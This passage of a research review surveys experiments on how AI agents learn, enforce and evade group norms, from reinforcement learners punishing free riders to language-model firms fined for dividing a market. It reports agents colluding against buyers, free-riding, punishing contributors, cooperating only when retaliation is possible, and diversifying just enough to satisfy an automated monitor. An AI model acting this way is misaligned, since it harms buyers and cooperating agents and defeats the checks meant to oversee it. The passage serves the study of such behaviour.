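In the main experiments, β was twice α, so agents lost more by punishing against the group's pattern than they gained by following it. The extra reward reinforces any pattern in the group's punishments. Agents punish almost at random at first, but if they happen to punish free riders slightly more often than others, the classifiers learn the pattern and the agents earn more by repeating it. Punishment then makes free riding less rewarding, and agents learn to avoid it. *The fitness landscape of social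 norms in social dilemmas* (2026) develops a theory for such experiments that draws on correlated equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it. The public record helps supply such a signal.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field with 384 places for berries and can replant any of them as red, green or blue. The more of the field a colour covers, the faster its berries grow, and under the game's growth rule a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, so they disagree about which colour to plant. All of them would also rather eat than plant. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, the agents eat apples, which grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds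 of pollution.

Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and tend to turn grey when they eat without working, so free riders are easy to spot. Any agent can hit another with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps.

Over 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the classifier ended up with one colour covering more than half of the berries on average, and earned more in total than groups without it. Over ten runs of Clean Up, groups with the classifier concentrated more on one kind of pollution and again earned more. These totals include the losses from punishment but not the extra reward for punishing. The groups with the classifier used the beam about as often in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, so the improvement must have come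 from better-chosen targets.

In Clean Up, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with the full public record. The classifier had to stop learning partway through training. When it kept learning, total reward rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifier may lose the ability to recognize free riding once free riders become rare, or that it may learn from stray hits on cooperative agents.

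Agents use the beam to keep rivals from food as well as to punish, and the public record counts both uses as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues think that an early norm may have been as simple as hitting any agent that might compete for a visible berry. If marketing agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, they would make a public record unreliable in the same way.

The classifier also depends on visible cues. In an early version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents kept recolouring berries so that others wouldn't mistake them for free riders, until the researchers changed how agents turn grey. Misleading posts have no such visible marker, and a similar system would reward sellers for looking honest.

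### How a harmless rule gave agents practice

Vinitsky and colleagues let the norm emerge from the agents' behaviour. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had fixed it in advance and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey it, in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Eight agents at a time gather berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry is worth only 1 point to that agent.

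An agent that eats a forbidden berry gets a mark that the other agents can see but it can't. When one agent punishes another, the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has a mark, the punisher also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. If a platform paid and fined reporters at these rates, a reporter who thought a violation had probability *q* would expect to gain 15*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Most of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms don't immediately penalize a false report in this way.

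Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules:

- no rules, so nobody gets a mark and punishing never pays
- an important rule against the poisonous berry
- the important rule and a "silly rule" against one harmless berry

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because by the time it took effect they had eaten many other berries. A 35-point penalty soon after they ate the poison was much easier to connect with its cause.

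With rules, the agents consistently learned to stop punishing unmarked agents first, then to punish marked ones more effectively, and finally to avoid forbidden berries. They had little reason to comply until others could punish reliably.

The silly rule initially led agents to eat more forbidden berries and punish each other more often. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries and spent less time poisoned than groups with only the important rule, although they had two kinds of berry to avoid. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022 version) that hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Practice in punishing agents that ate the harmless berry therefore improves enforcement of the important rule, which makes that rule easier to learn.

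This practice loses the group 20 points, the value of five berries, for each correct punishment and 55 points for each mistaken one. Preventing a poisoning saves 3 points on every later berry, so it takes seven berries to make up for one correct punishment. When Köster and colleagues divided the 2020 training runs into ten stages, groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in total only in stages three to five. The stage-five result is no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In later stages, these groups still avoided poison better but no longer had a clear lead in total reward.

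The silly rule also made enforcement more stable. Some groups with only the important rule learned not to punish unmarked agents but later started again, which didn't happen in groups with both rules. The benefit in the middle of training tended to be larger with more agents, more types of berry or slower poison, though the increase wasn't steady.

These agents had to learn to move, aim and recognise a mark from raw pixels. A language model can already fill in a report, so it would probably learn less from extra rules. The game also marks every violator correctly, and berries are so plentiful that agents gain nothing by harming a rival. Both conditions make accurate punishment much easier to learn than it would be on a marketing platform.

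### Boycotts by compliant agents

Peers can also sanction a violator without any special weapon, by competing harder for what it wants. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with five agents that gather apples. A rule forbids taking more than three apples at a time. Four agents comply, and one takes up to five. A detector identifies the violator, and the compliant agents train on a new reward:

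own apples − *B* × violator's apples.

The number *B* sets the strength of the boycott. The table gives the average number of apples per agent in an episode.

| *B* | Each compliant agent | Violator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

When all five comply, each gathers 984.7 apples. A violator therefore stops gaining from breaking the rule somewhere between *B* = 0.5 and *B* = 1. At *B* = 1, each compliant agent loses 26.5 apples to the boycott, about three times the 8.7 it lost to the violation. The boycott is worthwhile only if the violator reforms fairly soon.

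Sun and colleagues build the boycott into every compliant agent and assume that at least 80% of agents comply from the start. On a platform with many owners, each owner could leave the boycott out of their own agent and let the others bear the burden. The experiments don't test whether the system would still work if owners did this.

### A central regulator that sets quotas and fines

Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (2025), assigned enforcement to a central regulator. They argue that peer punishment is unsuitable where most agents are self-interested and the system can't let them harm each other. For example, most societies don't want burglary victims to beat up burglars.

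Their model is a norm-enhanced Markov game. A Markov game is the standard mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared environment. In this version, the players also see the current norm, and an added regulator can change it.

Five players each take up to 1,500 units per round from a common stock. The stock regrows by the same formula as the fish in Ye and Steinhardt's lake, but with a capacity of 50,000 units. Growth peaks at 3,750 units per round, when the stock is 25,000. At that level, the players could each take 750 units per round indefinitely, half their maximum. The regulator is itself a reinforcement learner. It observes the remaining stock and how recent growth compares with consumption, then adjusts the quota and the fine for exceeding it. Its reward rises with the players' total consumption, so letting them empty the stock early would reduce its reward.

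An episode lasts at most 1,000 turns, or 200 rounds. When the regulator could change the norm every 50 turns, consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, 80% of what 200 rounds of peak growth would provide. Consumption later dropped by about a third, which Cheang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. When the regulator could act only every 500 turns, consumption never reached that level, perhaps because the regulator had less practice and reacted too late to save the stock.

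In a second experiment, Cheang and colleagues fixed the severity of the fine. The two harsher settings led to higher consumption than the two milder ones. Letting the regulator adjust the severity brought no noticeable improvement. The researchers didn't test fines above the regulator's upper limit, so the results can't show when a fine becomes too harsh.

Central enforcement removes the motive for false accusations, because players can't sanction each other, and spares them the burden of enforcement. But its success depends on the regulator's information and the goal its designer chose. Here, the regulator bases its fines on exact measurements of consumption. A platform can't measure honesty that precisely, and a regulator rewarded for total attention might tolerate misleading posts that attract attention.

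### Agents that have to work out local norms

Recent work still finds that rewarding only the task may not be enough. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One received only the task reward and did poorly. The other was also rewarded for predictability and two other principles drawn from human coordination, and it performed about as well as a language model that reasoned from the same principles.

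That approach requires the designer to know the norms in advance. A marketing agent may move between platforms whose norms differ, change or are unwritten. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who worked on the silly-rule experiments, proposes building AI systems with normative competence. Such systems can detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust both their own conduct and their sanctions of others.

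Hadfield mainly argues that no list of rules can cover every case, so agents need to judge how their community would classify new ones. Hadfield also wants agents to take part in enforcement, for example by refusing to deal with a company that ignores the law. If AI agents replaced human business partners and didn't do this, companies would have less reason to behave well.

An agent that predicts sanctions accurately can also predict when it will get away with a violation. Hadfield therefore treats compliance as a separate requirement, meaning that an agent must follow the community's norms even when a violation would go unpunished.

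*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models learn unfamiliar norms. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a shop, where 5 to 9 scripted agents are subject to a hidden norm. The 50 norms are arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the researchers test whether the newcomer can complete its tasks without breaking the norm.

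Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so it had much more trouble discovering norms than following them. The best human participant on each norm succeeded in 88.0% of tests, but this figure leaves out weaker participants and covers only half of the norms. Newer models are available and may do better.

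Reinforcement learners that trained from scratch for a million steps on each norm succeeded in only 8.0% or 12.7% of tests, depending on their design. One of them reached all of its goals when the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7% with the penalties in place. It may have learned to avoid penalties by no longer pursuing its goals. Heavy penalties on a platform could similarly teach agents to stop posting or reporting.

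The language models learned mostly from their own violations. They learned less from seeing other agents punished and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being sanctioned, but revised the belief only after it received a red X itself.

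This weakens removal as a deterrent, because only the agents that remain can learn from it. An agent might learn more from a warning or a short suspension.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on norms it hadn't trained on rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents. The test covers only part of Hadfield's proposal, since the newcomer has no way to sanction anyone. Sanctions in the test are also immediate and always correct, which they can't be in real communities.

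### Learning a harmful norm

These learning methods include no check on whether a norm is worth having. In Allelopathic Harvest, none of the agents prefers blue berries, yet some groups settled on blue. In Sun and colleagues' apple game, a boycott made compliance the more profitable choice even though the rule slightly reduced the group's total harvest. Without the boycott, the five agents gathered about 4,967 apples when one broke the rule and 4,924 when all complied. Sun and colleagues defend the rule as a way to protect the resource in the long run, but in their game a new tree appears whenever overharvesting kills one.

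A norm could do much more damage on a marketing platform. If most sellers exaggerate, they might sanction anyone who publicly corrects a false claim, and a classifier trained on those sanctions would learn to label corrections as violations. Sellers could also punish rivals for cutting prices. That would raise the sellers' total reward, so a regulator that looked only at their income would approve. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that their design might lead to harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many such norms, but it is unlikely to be an advantage on a commercial platform.

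One reply is that a poor norm can be better than none. Under the growth rule of Allelopathic Harvest, an all-blue field is worth roughly twice as much to the group as an evenly mixed one, though a third less than an all-red or all-green one. This argument applies to problems where agreement matters more than what the agents agree on. It doesn't apply to a norm that protects deception, because stronger agreement on that norm does more harm.

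Training without sanctions wouldn't guarantee fair behaviour either. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that developed in-group behaviour in a foraging game, where two agents earn more from an interaction if they have collected the same resources.

A more practical reply is to let agents enforce norms but not decide them. Köster and colleagues compare their game to medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and ordinary people enforced it. Hadfield proposes digital institutions that would tell AI agents which behaviour a community considers punishable. Their members would be chosen democratically, not by AI companies. For a marketing platform, this could mean published rules that peer disapproval can't override, such as a ban on false product claims. Buyers would also need a say in those rules, since they bear much of the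 harm.

Someone must also be able to correct a bad norm later. In the Classifier Norm Model, each agent's idea of what the group punishes stays fixed once its classifier stops learning, even if the group has settled on the wrong norm. But in Clean Up, the early gains from cooperation disappeared when the classifiers kept learning.

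## Language models that pay to reward or punish each other

Researchers usually have to make punishment profitable before reinforcement learners will use it well. Language models start with habits learned from human writing, and people often pay to enforce norms, so the models might do the same without special training.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a game where agents can spend their own tokens to reward or punish each other, an option earlier work had left out. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had let language model agents draw on a common resource in GovSim, the simulation Ye and Steinhardt adapted for their fishery. The smaller models used up the resource despite good intentions.

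More recent models can do better, but their restraint is fragile. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams for a shared reward. In their fishing game, its agents asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a similar game with groups of five agents. Groups of agents trained to be antisocial lasted an average of 1.1 months out of a possible 12, and one such agent among four ordinary ones was enough to break cooperation. Paid sanctions are one way the other four could respond.

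### How much punishment it takes

In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Members of one group can reward and punish each other, and members of the other can't. Each agent then decides how many tokens to contribute to its group's pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members, whatever each one put in. If an agent contributes *c* tokens, and the *N* members of its group contribute *C* in total, the agent earns

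(20 − *c*) + 1.6*C*/*N*.

Members of the sanctioning group then receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gives its target one token, and a token spent on punishment takes three away. This stage adds

20 − *s* + *r* − 3*p*,

where *s* is the number of tokens the agent spends on sanctions, *r* the reward tokens it receives and *p* the punishment tokens it receives. In the sample records, agents in the other group also get 20 tokens at this stage, so joining the sanctioning group brings no bonus.

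Suppose all seven agents join the sanctioning group and contribute everything. Each gets 32 tokens from the pool and keeps its second 20, for a total of 52. If one agent withholds its 20 tokens, the pool pays each member only 27.4. The free rider ends up with 67.4 tokens and the other six with 47.4 each, so it gains 15.4 while the others lose 27.4 between them. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 40.

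Five punishment tokens would take 15 from the free rider, who would still come out slightly ahead. Six would take 18, so one token from each of the six other members is enough to make the free rider worse off for withholding.

Each member still does better if the others pay for the punishment. Contributions are final before sanctioning starts, so punishing can only benefit a member in later rounds. If the free rider contributes 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other six members gains about 4.6 tokens, whether or not it punished. A member that spent one token on punishment therefore nets about 3.6, but it would have kept the full 4.6 if another member had spent that token instead.

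A single member could even send all six tokens and earn them back within two rounds if the target kept contributing. In a known last round, though, the punisher would have no chance to earn them back. The printed instructions don't announce a last round, which should help preserve the incentive to punish.

Rewards can also support cooperation, but they take more tokens. A contributor would need to receive 16 more reward tokens than a free rider. The group can afford this, because each member can give out 16 tokens and get 16 back. But a member that accepts rewards and gives none is 16 tokens better off, so members have an incentive to free-ride on the rewards too. Members also have to pay rewards every round, whereas a credible threat of punishment costs nothing as long as everyone complies.

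### People punished and the models rewarded

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based the game on a human experiment in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006). Participants in that experiment increasingly moved to the sanctioning group, even if they had preferred the other one at first. The table compares the human participants with the models and counts contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. Models marked with an asterisk had one run, and the others had five.

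| Players | Contribution (of 20) | In sanctioning group (%) | Punishments per reward | Free-riding (%) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9 | 1.66 | near 0 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0.06 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0.00 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort* | 12.6 | 70.5 | 0.88 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
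| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0.71 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 0.22 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 47.6 | 0.08 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 0.60 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

The human figures for group choice and free-riding come from the final periods, while the model figures cover all 15 rounds, so the comparison slightly favors people.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, but every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence. It is weak evidence for that, because a group without free riders has nobody to punish, and Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o never contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

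In a robustness check, each punishment token took away only one token instead of three, so deterring a free rider would have required 16 tokens instead of six. Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens on average in the single run with this rule, so its cooperation apparently didn't depend on the threat of punishment. Llama only played with copies of itself, so we don't know how it would treat a persistent free rider.

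The payoffs also show that agents lost tokens to punishment. Llama's contributions alone would have earned each agent about 51.2 tokens per round, but the agents received 46.8. Rewards only transfer tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. The missing 4.4 tokens therefore imply that each agent spent about 1.1 tokens per round on punishment. GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer than Llama and still earned slightly more, because it hardly punished. Llama's payoffs varied a lot between runs, however, so the order of the two could easily change. o1-mini earned less than the 40 tokens that agents get if nobody contributes or punishes.

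### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models often fail to sustain cooperation. o1-mini fits this description well, and wrote in one explanation that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The claim that more reasoning means less cooperation fits the other reasoning models less well. At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning group and never free-rode. It contributed a moderate amount and mostly stuck to it, which is a different failure from exploiting the others. The three o3-mini rows are the only ones that vary the amount of reasoning within one model, and the average contribution rises with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The last figure comes from a single run in which nearly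 a third of the contributions counted as free-riding, so the rise doesn't show that reasoning helps, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim. The remaining comparisons are between models that differ in much more than reasoning.

Even o1-mini doesn't seem to calculate its payoffs carefully. When the researchers raised the pool multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, o1-mini lost less on each token it contributed, yet its average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. When they described the same game as a community project, its free-riding rate fell from 69% to 46%. These results also come from single runs.

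The game also removes reputation, one of the main selfish reasons to cooperate. Agents see what everyone did in the last five rounds, but the game shuffles the identity numbers every round, so nobody can build a reputation or recognise a repeat offender. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, reasoning models that otherwise never helped often did so once recipients could comment on them publicly. Being watched can also affect punishment. In simulations from *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of agents punished a selfish act when others could see their decision, compared with 48.9% in private. The shuffling applied to every model, so it can't explain why o1-mini did worse than Llama. But reasoning models might do better on a platform with stable accounts.

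These models all date from early 2025 or before. No published study appears to have repeated the game with current frontier models, but tests of cooperation without paid sanctions suggest that the simple division into reasoning and non-reasoning models hasn't held up. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than its reasoning ability did. Reasoning made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% for its "thinking" version.

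Step-by-step reasoning can make a large difference in other models, so its effect evidently depends on the model. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that asking Qwen3-8B to reason this way lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

Recent reasoning models also seem to cooperate depending on what others do. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 had an average cooperation score of 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. Such an agent may behave well under enforcement and badly without it. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 but never in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time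 in the last round. These models already have successors, and Affonso found that cooperation can change sharply from one generation to the next.

### Later tests of paid punishment

Punishment worked most clearly in a study by Zarov and colleagues, who tested their model in a public goods game at several points during its training. Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 31% to 81% of the endowment, and in most runs from the later stages of training nobody contributed in the final round. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The model's cooperation in other games also came to depend more on circumstances. For example, it became less willing to join a hunt that succeeds only if enough others take part, and its reasoning shifted to the safety of a guaranteed payoff.

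Punishment helps smaller models much less. Bin Tareaf ran a ten-round game with four agents, in which one point spent on punishment again removed three. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, in one case by 53% of the endowment. In the typical model, agents paid to punish in 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, although falling contributions may have provoked some of the punishment. Two models never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

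Part of this result is a ceiling effect. Without punishment, four of the models already contributed at least 97% of their endowment by the last round, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. The ceiling effect doesn't explain why contributions fell.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar pattern in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the human data Teo uses for comparison, punishment raises final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. In the models, punishment lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The largest model contributed only 8 of its 20 tokens without punishment, so it had plenty of room to contribute more, but it contributed 7.5 with punishment. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

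A market simulation in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) produced a similar result. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents traded goods, and each could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. In one version, an agent could anonymously give up one unit of its own utility to reduce another agent's by three. Over 200 rounds, honest agents in this version earned 685 units each, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk. The gap was already large in the first 50 rounds, before the researchers added agents programmed to cheat.

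Ng and Shen blame the result on agents leaving enforcement to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if no agent had sanctioned another, they would have finished roughly where they did without the option. To finish 43% lower, they must have damaged each other with sanctions or traded less because they feared them. Each version ran only once, so some of the gap may be chance. DeepSeek-V3 had also done well in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, where the prompts suggested no goal. Ng and Shen told it that it had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise its own utility, which is closer to how a company might instruct a marketing agent.

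Language models may not choose paid punishment when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their society should have. They proposed many penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation would administer. No group proposed that agents pay to punish each other, although an evolutionary search for good rules did produce such a rule.

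These tests don't support relying on rival agents to pay for enforcement. Punishment worked when a large model responded to it, but smaller models spent heavily on punishment and got nothing back. The positive results may also be hard to generalise. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites an evolving donor game in which costly punishment helped sustain cooperation, but only in one model's population.

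### Punishing the agents that contribute most

Punishment can fail because agents, like people, aim it at the wrong targets. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with sixteen groups of participants from different places. According to *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), many participants paid to punish those who had contributed. In some places, this was common enough to cancel the benefit of punishment. Contributors faced the harshest punishment in places with a weak rule of law and little sense of civic duty.

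One possible explanation is that free riders take revenge on the people they suspect of having punished them. Other experiments have found that when retaliation is possible, cooperators become less willing to punish and cooperation breaks down. Shuffling identities prevents agents from building a reputation, but it also makes it harder to take revenge on a particular agent.

Teo's models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters also gave more punishment to agents that contributed more. At 7 billion parameters, each extra token contributed was associated with 0.54 more punishment. If that figure counts punishment points, an agent lost 1.6 tokens to punishment for each extra token it contributed, on top of the 0.6 it lost by putting the token in the pool. An agent that learned from this would contribute less. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, as a useful enforcer should.

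Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the pattern was already there in round 1, before any agent had been punished. Teo suggests that these models pick out whichever agent stands out most. But the pattern disappeared at 3 billion parameters, and at 7 billion it was reversed in round 1.

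In Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, some false reports may have been honest mistakes about whether a post was misleading. But Teo's agents misdirected sanctions even though they could see exactly what everyone had contributed, so better evidence alone won't stop all such sanctions. In a public goods game, the rules could forbid punishing anyone who contributed more than the group's average. A marketing platform has no comparable measure of honesty, so it would still need a verifier.

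## Published penalties and mediation in simulated markets

Language models that pay to punish each other often waste the money or punish the wrong agents. A platform can instead monitor the agents with its own software and apply penalties from a published list. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such a system in a simulated market. The violation was market division, a form of collusion in which competing firms each leave some products to the others.

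### Why two firms would divide a market

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, designed the market. Two firms, each run by a language model, decide every round how much to make of products A and B. In the version with penalties, each firm can make up to 100 units in total. If the two firms together make *Q* units of a product, its price in dollars is

100 − *Q*/2.

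Firm 1 pays $40 to make a unit of A and $50 to make a unit of B, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see the results of earlier rounds.

In the competitive benchmark, each firm chooses the best response to the other's output. Each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800.

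Either firm could then earn an extra $200 in the next round by making 20 units of the other product. But its rival would probably do the same, and a return to competition would cost each firm $356 per round. So both have a reason to stay out of each other's market, even without an agreement.

Buyers lose more than the firms gain. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by $889 per round, while the firms' combined profit rises by $711.

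### From a warning to a fine and back

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion, market division and holding back output, and a warning that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a published file called a governance graph listed every status a firm could have and every permitted move between statuses. The enforcement software could make only the listed moves, and it logged each one.

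Suppose firm 2 stops making product A. After each round, a program that uses fixed thresholds and no language model checks the firms' output for simultaneous changes, unusual similarity that persists, products dominated by one firm, and firms that concentrate on one product. If firm 1 now dominates A, the program opens a case and firm 2 might receive a warning, which costs nothing. Firm 2's next prompt states that it is under review, that penalties will follow if the problem persists, and that it should diversify. The prompt also includes firm 1's status.

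If the division continues, firm 2 pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%. On a profit of $1,800, the three fines are $630, $1,350 and $1,800. Dividing the market brings in an extra $356 per round, so the lowest fine meets the deterrence condition if the chance of paying it is at least 57%. The last step is suspension, which forces production to zero for a few rounds.

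A warning expires after a set time. A fined firm that spreads its production properly for two rounds earns a credit, which it can use to reduce its penalty and regain good standing. In one run, a firm operated by Gemini 2.5 Flash had done this by round 23. In another run, a firm operated by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in fines by round 25 and had no clean rounds.

Over 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and granted 30 credits. It blocked 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough rounds in a row.

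### Results for each pair of models

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run from tier 0, no sign of collusion, to tier 4, severe collusion. The mean tier was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforced penalties. The share of severe cases was 50.0%, 44.4% and 5.6%, respectively. The table gives the mean tier for each pair of models, with 15 runs per cell.

| Firms run by | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
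|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast (both) | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini (both) | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (both) | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforced penalties lowered the tier for all six pairs. If they had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32. Firms run by different models divided the market about as much as firms run by the same model.

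The ban made no reliable difference on average, but it may have affected some models. Tiers fell by 0.80 for Grok-4 Fast and rose by 0.67 for GPT-5 Mini. Each change is about two standard errors, so chance could explain either one.

The comparison also gave the penalties an advantage. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the ladder, discarded those that failed to reduce severe division, and then collected fresh runs with the version they chose, but they used a single fixed text for the ban.

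### Whether buyers benefited

The tiers depend on how concentrated each product's market is and how much each firm specialises. The main measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared market shares. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly.

Some specialisation is efficient here because each firm makes one product more cheaply. The tiers therefore count only concentration and specialisation above the competitive benchmark, where each firm supplies 64% of the product it makes more cheaply and the HHI is 0.54. But concentration above the benchmark doesn't always hurt buyers, and firms can hurt buyers without it. The table applies the price formula and the tier rules to four possible outcomes, assuming both firms behave alike.

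| Units of cheaper and dearer product per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | $2,689 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (full division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | $3,613 | 4 |
| 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,582 | $1,800 | 0 |

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in Lin and colleagues' original experiments often settled on roughly 80 and 5 units. This counts as severe collusion, although buyers pay less than they would under competition. In the last row, the firms hold down output of both products without specialising more than competitors would. Buyers pay the same price as under full division, yet the run counts as free of collusion. The check for simultaneous changes might catch the firms cutting output, but no check would detect that output stayed low.

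The enforcement program uses much the same measures as the tiers, and it sends firms notices to diversify. A fall in the tier therefore shows that firms changed the behavior the program measures, which may or may not have lowered prices. A fined firm can regain its standing once the HHI is 0.65 or less, a level at which one firm can still have 77% of a product. The average HHI was about 0.63 under enforcement, compared with 0.80 without rules. An average just below the limit could be chance, but it would also be expected if firms diversified only as much as they had to.

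The paper's main results cover concentration, specialisation and profit, but not prices or buyers' surplus, for which profit is a poor substitute. The "profit excess" of 26.6 without rules compares profit over the whole run with competitive profit in a single round, so it does not mean that profits were 27 times higher than normal. The two firms earned as much as they would have in 27.6 competitive rounds. That would be 11% above the competitive level in a run of 25 rounds and 45% below it in a run of 50.

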